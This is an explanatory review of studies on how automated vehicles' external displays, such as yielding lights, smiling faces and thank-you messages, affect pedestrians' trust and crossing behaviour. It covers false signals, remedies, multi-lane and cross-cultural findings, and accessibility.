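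A car that fails to thank a pedestrian puts nobody in danger, because thanks usually come after the two have settled who goes first. In Colley and colleagues' experiment, where the car always announced that it was stopping, leaving out the reply reduced the car's perceived friendliness far more than its perceived safety.

Such omissions could be common, since the depth camera in that study missed about a third of the gestures. People who had seen others get a reply might feel snubbed, though that too is conjecture.

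Thanking a pedestrian who did not yield could be worse than failing to thank one who did. A car that pushes ahead of a pedestrian and then displays "Thank you" may seem sarcastic. The car might do this if its software mistook a raised hand meaning "stop" for a wave meaning "go ahead". The error would be dangerous and would also seem insolent, and most people would be furious at a driver who did the same.

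Researchers could test these ideas in virtual reality with a car that fails to stop while showing a smile, a plain light or no signal, using a different group of participants for each. Participants would need to rate their anger, surprise and sense of having been deceived as well as their trust, because trust could fall equally in two groups that feel very different emotions.

### Repairing trust

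The pedestrian experiments tested only one remedy, showing correct signals after the failure, and it appears to work after a single failure. Warning people in advance might also reduce the effect of a failure. Hensch and colleagues cite a study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Drivers' acceptance of the system fell sharply after failures they had not been warned about. Pedestrians are harder to warn than drivers because they haven't bought or signed up for anything.

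Walker and colleagues, as summarised in the editorial *Trust in Automated Vehicles*, argue that people need to experience many situations, including malfunctions, before their trust matches what a system can do. A public demonstration in which a display sometimes fails, at walking pace and with an engineer present, could provide some of that experience. Holländer and colleagues also recommend training people to expect that the technology may fail, and they want developers to agree on common signals. Common signals would also help trust recover, because a correct signal from one company's car would confirm what people had learned from another's.

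A car could apologize for a wrong signal by displaying "Sorry", much as a driver raises a hand after cutting someone up. But it would first have to detect its mistake, and the fault that produced the wrong signal could easily hide the error as well. If the car is going to repeat the mistake, a sincere-looking apology would also restore unwarranted trust.

Recovered trust is desirable only if the fault has been fixed. Robotaxis in one fleet run much the same software, so a flaw in one may be in all of them, and pedestrians cannot tell whether the company has fixed it. Operators, who have this information, could publish how often their displays contradict what their vehicles do. This would give a pedestrian who has seen a wrong signal a better reason to trust later ones than a single correct signal does.

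## Can a display lead people to step out when they should wait?

A display can lead people to step out when they should wait, at least in a simulator. When a car switched on its yielding light and then drove on at full speed, 19 of 53 people were on the road as it passed. In a smaller headset study with a similar fault, nobody stepped out. No experiment seems to have compared a friendly face with a plain light in this situation, so we can only infer whether a smile would make the mistake more likely.

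### A yielding light on a car that did not stop

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) had 60 students and university employees each cross a virtual street 50 times in the walk-in simulator at Leeds. A car came round a corner at 48 km/h towards a single lane 4.2 metres wide. In each block of 12 trials, the car yielded eight times, starting to brake either 33 or 43 metres away, and drove past four times. A bright white light band on the car pulsed in six of the eight yielding trials and never when it drove past. For half the participants, the light came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the other half, one second after. The researchers had told everyone that a lit car was yielding and that an unlit one might or might not be.

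In trials 37 and 50, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed. By trial 37, each person had seen the light come on correctly 18 times in the main experiment.

The researchers left out seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not yielding, which they considered unrealistic. This is how many of the other 53 were on the road as the car passed:

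| | Light usually before braking (28 people) | Light usually after braking (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First false light | 10 (36%) | 9 (36%) |
| Second false light | 0 | 5 (20%) |

Some of these people were just over the edge of the road, while others were more than a metre into it and the car hit them. In *External Human-Machine Interfaces can fail!*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Kaleefathullah (2020) counts crashes instead and reports that about 30% of each group were hit at the first false light.

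The light clearly caused this. Before the first false light, each of the 53 had watched an unlit car drive past at the same speed 12 times, and only four had ever been on the road as it passed.

At 48 km/h, a car covers 38 metres in about 2.8 seconds, and crossing the lane at a normal walking pace takes about three, so someone who set off as soon as the light came on could not get across in time. Someone who waited two seconds would have seen the car 11 metres away and still at full speed. Most participants stopped at the kerb, and then about a third walked out after the light came on. A few noticed their mistake and stepped back.

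Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected more mistakes from people used to the early light, because these people had learned to act before the car's motion confirmed the signal. They found no such difference at the first false light, and at the second, people used to the early light made fewer mistakes. The researchers suggest that the early light gave people time to wait and check the car's motion and still benefit from the signal, while the late light left too little time for both. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it is based on five people.

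Trust in the car fell to about 2 out of 10 during the false signals and rebounded at the next correct one. In the early-light group, however, it stayed lower over the following block than in the block before. Both groups also set off later than before.

On a real street, the share of people who step out could be higher or lower than 36%. It could be lower because nobody can get hurt in a simulator, and the seven excluded participants show that some people act accordingly. The researchers had also vouched for the light, and had made it brighter because some people in pilot tests had overlooked it. The share could be higher because pedestrians who have met hundreds of reliable displays might check less than people who had seen 18.

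### Why nobody stepped out in the headset study

The 18 people in Holländer and colleagues' experiment did what the display indicated in all 207 runs where it was correct. Nobody crossed in the nine runs where it was wrong, which seems to contradict the Leeds result.

But only four or five of those nine people faced the dangerous fault, a green figure on a car that drove on. If each had a 36% chance of stepping out, as in Leeds, the chance that none of them would do so is

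0.64⁴ ≈ 17% for four people, or 0.64⁵ ≈ 11% for five

The two results are therefore compatible, and the Leeds experiment is much better evidence of how often the dangerous fault misleads people, because 53 people faced it.

Holländer and colleagues draw on a distinction between two forms of overtrust. People can underestimate how likely a system is to fail, or how bad the consequences would be. Their participants trusted the display from the first encounter, before they had any reason to, which fits the first form. Still, four of the 18 said afterwards that they had waited longer to see whether the car would stop.

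### A false light adds as much as a true one

Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022), in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, asked whether people would go by the light or by the car's motion when the two disagreed. In their online study, 149 people watched videos of a small car and a bus approaching through a shared space at 30 km/h. The vehicle either braked or kept its speed, and it had no light, a steady light showing that it was driving itself, or a light that began to pulse 25 metres away to show that it would yield. Each video stopped when the vehicle was 11 metres away. These are people's average ratings of their willingness to cross at that moment, from 1 to 7:

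| Vehicle | No light | Steady light | Pulsing light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, braking | 3.96 | 4.17 | 5.75 |
| Small car, keeping its speed | 1.89 | 2.22 | 3.55 |
| Bus, braking | 3.78 | 4.17 | 5.67 |
| Bus, keeping its speed | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.54 |

The pulsing light raised willingness to cross by 1.7 to 1.9 points in every row, whether it was true or false. People were always less willing to cross when the vehicle kept its speed, but they did not discount the light when the motion contradicted it. A small car that drove on with a false light seemed almost as safe to cross in front of (3.55) as one braking without a light (3.96).

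The false light also made people rate the vehicle's behaviour as better for their safety. The rating was 3.58 for the small car and 3.73 for the bus, against 2.37 for both with no light. People found the bus more threatening and dangerous than the car, but the false light still misled them.

These ratings are still below the midpoint of the scale, so the average person leaned towards waiting. Speed is also harder to judge on a home computer than at a kerb, which may have made people rely more on the light. Lau and colleagues cite a study by Dey and colleagues (2020) in which people relied mainly on the vehicle's motion when the display contradicted it. The Leeds experiment suggests both findings can be right, since about two-thirds of its participants did not end up in front of the car.

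### One false light in 400

An invented example shows how a display can be very reliable and still catch people out. Suppose that cars yield to a pedestrian in 80% of encounters. The display lights up in 99% of those and, by mistake, in 1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 encounters, 800 cars yield and 792 of them light up, while 200 do not yield and 2 of them light up. The share of lit displays that are false is

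2 / (792 + 2) ≈ 0.25%, or about 1 in 400

A pedestrian who encounters 100 lit displays has a 78% chance of never seeing a false one. If they wait two seconds each time to check that the car is slowing, they will wait about 13 minutes in total for every false display they catch. That is worthwhile if it prevents a crash, but each wait seems pointless, so people have a strong reason to stop checking. They may know that displays can fail and still be unprepared when one does.

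In the crossing game described by Şahin and colleagues, which uses invented payoffs, stepping out is worthwhile only if the vehicle's chance of yielding is above 99.8%. A lit display in this example means a 99.75% chance, so a pedestrian who relied on the display alone would do better to wait.

The same display is also less reliable in places where cars yield less often:

| Cars yield in | Lit displays that are false |
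|---|---|
| 95% of encounters | 1 in 1,882 |
| 80% | 1 in 397 |
| 50% | 1 in 100 |
| 20% | 1 in 26 |

Someone who learns to trust the display in a shared space, where nearly every car gives way, might rely on it just as much beside a faster road. There, the same equipment could be wrong at least 15 times as often.

Good experience with an AV can also change what people think its signals mean. *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020) tested a signal meant to deter people from crossing in front of an approaching AV. People who had not ridden in the vehicle understood the signal and waited. Those who had taken a ride and come to trust the vehicle thought the signal meant that the vehicle had seen them and would stop. The display worked as designed, but their trust led them to misread it.

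### Would a friendly face make it worse?

The closest study to a direct test, *On face value*, was not about false signals. Large, Harvey and colleagues filmed 520 pedestrians on real roads as they encountered a car with a hidden driver. The car displayed a human face, a car motif, an abstract design or nothing.

Other findings suggest why a face might be more dangerous. Rouchitsas and Alm found that people decide faster when they see a smile than when they see a nod, which leaves them less time to notice that the car isn't slowing. People also readily take eyes to mean that the vehicle has seen them. If they then assume that it will stop, as the passengers who had come to trust their AV did, a friendly gaze could lead them to step out even when the car never signalled that it would yield.

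Courteous displays may also earn trust that they don't deserve, as the halo effect in Colley and colleagues' experiment suggests.

However, *Ghost on the Windshield* found that a smile is a less clear invitation than a nod. If people hesitate at a correct smile, some will also hesitate at one shown in error, so a signal that everyone understands could be more dangerous when it fails. The French survey also provides no evidence that a human-like display makes people reckless, since they heeded a warning from the lights no better than one from the smiling virtual driver.

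People seem to obey clear displays of any kind. Holländer (2022), in *Digitizing Human-to-Human Interaction for Automated Vehicles*, describes an earlier virtual reality experiment that compared a smiling car, the green figure and yellow hand, and an animated robot. Participants acted in line with the display in 99.8% of trials, and 46.9% said they had relied mainly on it. The symbols performed best overall. Compliance was so high that a smile could hardly have increased it, but the displays were never wrong.

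The evidence therefore doesn't show whether a face or a light leads more people to step out when they should wait. If a false light led 36% of people to step out and a false smile led 50%, a proper test would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

### Tying the signal to the brakes

The most direct remedy is to let the yielding light come on only when the car is braking, so that a car that kept its speed, like the one in Leeds, could never show it. The same rule would work for a smile.

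If the light comes on only after the car starts braking, pedestrians lose the early warning, which is much of what makes a display useful. In Leeds, people entered the road sooner when the light came on before the braking than when it came on after. A late light also doesn't seem to teach people to check that the car is braking, as the late-light group did no better at the first false signal and worse at the second. Linking the light to the brakes helps by preventing false signals, so it offers little protection if the link fails.

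A car can brake without yielding, which is why the braking light misled people in Eisele and colleagues' study. Designers can reduce this problem by making the light come on only if the software has decided to yield and the car is already braking.

A car that slows for someone else would still meet both conditions. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar ambiguity with a car that slowed either for the pedestrian or for traffic ahead. Kaleefathullah and colleagues give a more dangerous example, in which a car lights up for a pedestrian further down the road and passes a nearer pedestrian who thinks the signal is for them.

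### Describing the car without giving orders

Many designers prefer displays that describe what the car is doing over displays that tell pedestrians what to do. Bazilinskyy, Dodou and De Winter (2022), in *Crowdsourced assessment of 227 text-based eHMIs for a crossing scenario*, found that messages phrased from the pedestrian's point of view, such as "walk", were more compelling than those phrased from the vehicle's. Less compelling wording makes a true message less useful, but it should also reduce the harm a false one does.

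This remedy can't be enough by itself, because the light in Leeds gave no instruction either. It meant only that the car was yielding, and 36% of people still ended up on the road. Pedestrians treat information that a car is yielding as permission to cross, since they want to know only so they can decide whether to go.

A more detailed description of what the car is doing might help. Holländer's group designed a ground projection with separate patterns for a car that is moving, slowing, waiting or about to set off. They tested it with 18 people, both in normal operation and with simulated sensor failures, to see how people understood the display when it went wrong. But a pedestrian has to learn four patterns instead of one, and has only a few seconds to read them.

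### Staying dark when unsure

Designers can also set the display to light up only when the software calculates a very high probability that the car will yield. Suppose the display in the invented example now lights up for 90% of yielding cars instead of 99%, and for 0.1% of the others instead of 1%. In 10,000 encounters, it lights up falsely 2 times instead of 20. But it stays dark on 800 yielding cars instead of 80, and the pedestrians in front of them may wait longer than they need to.

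A more reliable display would probably make people check even less, so each false signal would be more dangerous, but fewer false signals are still safer overall. If 36% of people step out at a false light, the original display leads about seven people to step out in 10,000 encounters. The cautious display leads at most two to do so, even if everyone who sees a false light steps out.

The remedy also depends on what people make of a dark display. They can't tell whether the car is unsure, is not going to yield, or has no display at all. One alternative is to show how confident the car is. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 26 people in virtual reality, using a car that displayed either 90% or 20% as it braked. People trusted the car less and felt less safe at 20%. Some said they would wait at 20%, the intended response, but others would not cross at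 anything below 100%. Four thought the number was the battery level. The car stopped every time, so the experiment can't show whether a low number would keep people from stepping out when they should wait.

### Making the mistake survivable

Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a light may be meant for someone else. That could help, but such lessons probably fade, since by the calculation above a pedestrian could encounter hundreds of correct lights before needing the lesson. The teaching would also not reach visitors and young children.

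The other protection they mention is automatic emergency braking. The simulated car in Leeds drove on even when someone was in its path, which a working AV should not do. At 48 km/h, a car braking hard on a dry road can stop within about 11 metres once the brakes act. People who stepped out as soon as the light came on did so while the car was well over 20 metres away, so a car that detected them at once could have stopped. Emergency braking could not protect someone the car had failed to detect, and that person might still step out because of a light meant for the pedestrian next to them.

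## Do the findings hold for crowds, other cultures and repeated encounters?

Signals that help a pedestrian facing one vehicle can hinder a pedestrian facing several. On a simulated multi-lane road, displays in one lane shortened pedestrians' wait, while displays in two lanes lengthened it. Preferences also differed by culture. German participants clearly preferred a traffic symbol to a smiling face, while Chinese participants rated almost every option alike, including no display.

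### One face, several pedestrians

A vehicle shows one signal at a time but may be dealing with several people. Suppose a woman has just waved an AV through, a man behind her is still deciding whether to cross, and a teenager is blocking the way for fun. Happy eyes suit the woman, a yielding signal might suit the man, and the Sydney animations would show the teenager angry eyes. Whichever signal the vehicle shows, two of the three people see a message meant for someone else.

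A plain yielding light causes less trouble, because its message, "I am stopping", is true for everyone near where the vehicle will stop. The main remaining risk is that someone further along the kerb thinks the signal is meant for them.

Eyes on a vehicle can single out one person, which a light band cannot do. But everyone else then has to work out where the eyes are pointing, often from the side. Because the eyes can point at only one person at a time, the others might wrongly conclude that the vehicle has not detected them.

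### Two lanes, two messages

Even an accurate signal can mislead someone who has two lanes to cross. In the invented example of the yielding light, cars gave way in 80% of encounters and about one lit display in 400 was false. If a car in the next lane decides independently, there is a 20% chance that it will drive on, which is about 80 times the chance that the first car's signal is false. The real danger is smaller, because most people check the next lane and drivers often stop for someone already on the road, but making the display more reliable would not reduce it.

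*Are eHMIs always helpful?* tested this situation with 45 people aged 20 to 28. In virtual reality, they crossed two lanes of AVs travelling at about 14 km/h while a headset tracked their gaze. In every trial, the cars in one lane yielded and those in the other did not. The cars in each lane had either no display, an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop") or a description of what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving").

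The table shows how long people waited before crossing and, for the near lane, how much time passed between their leaving a car's path and the car reaching that point.

| Displays | Average wait | Time to spare, near lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 s | 2.6 s |
| Near lane only, instructions | 7.6 s | 1.8 s |
| Near lane only, descriptions | 8.9 s | 1.7 s |
| Far lane only, instructions | 9.1 s | 2.0 s |
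| Far lane only, descriptions | 9.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Both lanes, instructions | 13.6 s | 1.9 s |
| Both lanes, descriptions | 15.0 s | 1.6 s |
| Near lane instructions, far lane descriptions | 13.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Near lane descriptions, far lane instructions | 14.2 s | 1.2 s |

People waited longer with displays in both lanes than with none, but still left themselves less time. When the two lanes used different kinds of message, the average time fell below 1.5 seconds, which the researchers count as a serious conflict.

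They also counted how many people a signal in one lane had misled about the other lane. A person counted as misled if they spent less time both looking at the non-yielding cars and waiting for them than was normal when the other lane had no display. Misled people were not necessarily hit by a car, but they did have more serious conflicts.

When the near car drove on without a display and the far car showed "Walk", the signal misled 24 of the 45 people. When the far car showed "Braking", it misled only five. Adding a display to the near car did not always help. "Stop" on the near car and "Walk" on the far one still misled 21 people, possibly because "Stop" can look like a statement that the car itself is stopping.

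Participants nevertheless rated the instructions as more useful and more satisfying than the descriptions. Serious conflicts in the near lane were more common among those who trusted AVs or their displays more, and less common among those who said they understood the displays better. This pattern is consistent with overtrust.

The experiment used only text displays, so it doesn't show how a smile would affect pedestrians. But a smile that means "you can cross" works like an instruction, and a smiling car in the far lane could draw attention away from an expressionless one in the near lane.

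### Vehicles from both sides

Pedestrians in shared spaces can also meet vehicles from two directions. *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles* (Wilbrink and Oehl, 2026) describes a study of 40 people, aged 20 to 43, in a virtual shared space with a 20 km/h limit. One AV approached from each side, with two ordinary cars behind it. Either both AVs yielded, only one did, or neither did.

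Some AVs had a cyan light band that worked like the one on the Braunschweig van. In other trials, participants saw what a pair of augmented reality glasses would add to the street: the vehicle's planned path on the ground, and a white line where it would stop. These are the results when both vehicles yielded:

| Measure | No display | Light band | Glasses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the person started to cross | 13.9 s | 12.7 s | 11.5 s | 11.5 s |
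| Feeling safe (1 to 7) | 4.40 | 5.25 | 6.05 | 6.48 |

The light band therefore still helped with two vehicles, but it made crossing less mentally demanding only when both yielded. If one or neither did, people found the task as demanding as with no display, presumably because they had to compare two lights on opposite sides. The glasses made crossing less demanding in every case.

The glasses also remove confusion about whom a message is for, since each wearer sees only the information that concerns them. Wilbrink and Oehl warn that few people own such glasses and relying on them would leave everyone else without safety information. They therefore recommend a light for everyone, with glasses as an extra.

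People felt safer with the displays even when neither vehicle yielded (4.80 with the light and 5.48 with the glasses, compared with 4.45 without either). This need not be overtrust, because waiting feels safer when it is clear that the vehicles will drive on. The study analysed crossing times only when both vehicles yielded, so it does not show whether the displays caused overtrust or whether one vehicle's pulsing light would lead people into the path of the other.

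### Drivers and cyclists see the signal too

A vehicle's signals also reach cyclists and other drivers. Colley and colleagues designed *eHMI for All*, the experiment with the slowly pulsing light, to find out whether one signal can serve everyone. The cyan light ran around all four sides of the vehicle, and the 40 participants, aged 21 to 30, each took three roles:

- As a pedestrian, they crossed a two-lane road on which one AV stopped for them.
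- As a driver, they turned left at a junction where everyone had to wait for someone else.
- As a cyclist, they rode straight on while AVs turned right across their path.

Each scene also came with bystanders or with someone crossing the participant's path, which made 18 trials per person.

Averaged over the three roles, the light raised trust from 2.97 to 3.72 out of 5 and perceived safety from 0.64 to 1.62 on a scale from -3 to +3. Bystanders and crossing traffic did not significantly weaken these gains. Cyclists felt less safe than the other two groups and trusted the vehicles less than pedestrians did.

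The light made all three groups feel better, but it changed their behaviour less consistently. Drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner with the light, cyclists entered 1.4 seconds later, and pedestrians stepped out at about the same time. The cyclists may have slowed down to look at the light.

Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can work for all road users. Their experiment supports this only for vehicles that give way, because the AVs always yielded. The experiment is also weak evidence that the light strip is intuitive. They write that they did not explain it, but participants read in the introductory text that it would blink when the vehicle intended to let them cross.

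An emotional display would probably be harder for several road users to interpret at once than a cyan light. The light means the same to a cyclist as to a pedestrian, but a driver at the junction may see angry eyes without knowing whose behaviour triggered them.

### China, Germany and the United States

Most of the experiments recruited people in a single country, but Wesseling's (2025) doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human*, compared countries directly.

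The thesis begins with an online survey of 710 people: 251 in China, 239 in Germany and 220 in the United States. They watched videos of seven ways for an AV to communicate and rated each from 1 to 7. A screen on the front of the car was trusted most (5.06), followed by lights in the road (4.48), augmented reality (4.36) and a light strip (3.98). Germans and Americans favoured the screen more strongly than Chinese respondents, who were also keen on augmented reality and phone assistants.

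In all three countries, most people wanted the car to describe itself ("I brake, I see you") instead of advising them ("You can cross"). The shares were 58% in China, 63% in Germany and 61% in the United States. In the questionnaire, the preferred messages take the car's point of view, although Wesseling's summary says they take the road user's. Participants in the multi-lane study, however, rated instructions higher. People may prefer a car that gives no instructions when they think about it in general, but find instructions useful when they have to cross.

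Wesseling then compared a symbol with a smiling face in virtual reality. The 30 Chinese and 29 German participants, whose average age was 39, each saw streets modelled on those of their own country. As pedestrians at a crossing, they met a yielding AV that gave either no signal or one of six: a walking figure, a smiling face, a white or coloured light strip, or rising or falling tones. The face changed from neutral and white to a green smile.

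German participants rated the symbol highest for how intuitive it was, how well it helped them understand the vehicle, how safe they felt and how readily they would accept AVs. They rated the smile above no display.

Chinese participants rated everything higher than German participants did, with an average of 5.69 against 3.98 for feeling safe. They found the smile more intuitive than the white light strip, but did not rate any signal significantly higher than having no signal. Wesseling concludes that both symbols and human-like displays suit China, but the data support only the weaker claim that neither stood out. Wesseling notes that politeness and reluctance to criticise can raise ratings, in which case the scores would be a poor measure of how well each display worked.

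Behaviour would be a better guide, but Wesseling timed decisions only when participants were drivers. As pedestrians, they only rated the displays.

German participants liked the smile much more as pedestrians than as drivers. Across both countries, pedestrians' ratings of the smile and the symbol did not differ significantly. The smile's colour may have improved its ratings, because a coloured light strip improved ratings over no display while a white one did not.

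In another virtual reality experiment in the thesis, Chinese and German participants found familiar traffic signs and road markings more intuitive than designs based on supposedly universal tendencies. This favours signals that people already know from the road over signals meant to be understood without learning, as Semcon hoped a smile would be.

The smile in Wesseling's thesis meant that it was safe to cross, so the thesis does not show whether people in China and Germany would interpret sad or angry eyes the same way. Americans took part only in the survey.

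### After the first few encounters

Over repeated encounters, pedestrians could learn what a signal means, but they could also find a smile less appealing and become less likely to check that the vehicle is braking.

One participant in *eHMI for All* said that they had to learn the signals at first and that the encounters were easier afterwards. However, trial number had no significant effect on any rating or time. Participants may have learned the signals mostly from the introductory text, before the trials began.

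Eighteen trials are also few, since someone who passes five robotaxis a day would have that many encounters within four days. The trials were unusually predictable too, and Colley and colleagues acknowledge that participants soon learned where the vehicles would stop. Wilbrink and Oehl call for research on how trust, attention and reliance on displays change over the long term.

Novelty matters more for emotional displays than for plain lights. A plain light, like a turn signal, stays useful once people are used to it, but a thank-you is meant to make people feel something, and that feeling may fade with repetition. Researchers could use eye tracking to study this over months. If pedestrians looked at a displayed smile less each week and crossed just as before, the smile would no longer have much effect.

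### People who cannot use a face

Blind pedestrians can't see a smile on a car. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work in which visually impaired people preferred clear speech to other kinds of signal. Speech is ambiguous in a crowd, though, because everyone nearby hears it and a blind person can't see whom the car is addressing. Aiming a narrow beam of sound at one person might help.

People with low vision may see a face too late. Suppose that the curve of a smile is 3 centimetres deep. Someone with 6/60 vision, who must stand 6 metres away to see what most people see from 60, can make out a detail of that size from about

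0.03 / 0.0029 ≈ 10 metres

where 0.0029 is the smallest angle, in radians, that they can resolve. A car at 30 km/h covers that distance in 1.2 seconds. A large pulsing light would be easier to see, because they would only have to notice it getting brighter and dimmer.

The studies described here can't test these ideas. Colley and colleagues required normal or corrected vision, as did Wilbrink and Oehl, and Wesseling excluded people with colour-vision or physical impairments. Pedestrians in Wesseling's experiment rated the tones higher than no signal, but the experiment did not include the people who might need tones most.

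None of these studies included children either. Colley and colleagues list children's ability to interpret and use displays properly as an unsolved problem. A young child might mistake a smiling car for a friend and walk up to it, though this is speculation. Children who cannot read would not understand a written thank-you, and Wesseling left text out partly because of language barriers, dyslexia and differences in literacy.

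Some autistic people find facial expressions hard to interpret, and a car's simplified face could be easier or harder for them to interpret than a human face. None of the four studies reports separate results for autistic people.

A face could be combined with a light and a sound that carry the same message. Extra signals need not overload people. In Wilbrink and Oehl's experiment, adding the light band to the glasses did not make crossing more mentally demanding. But the light band and the glasses conveyed the same message, and a smile would also have to match the yielding light beside it.
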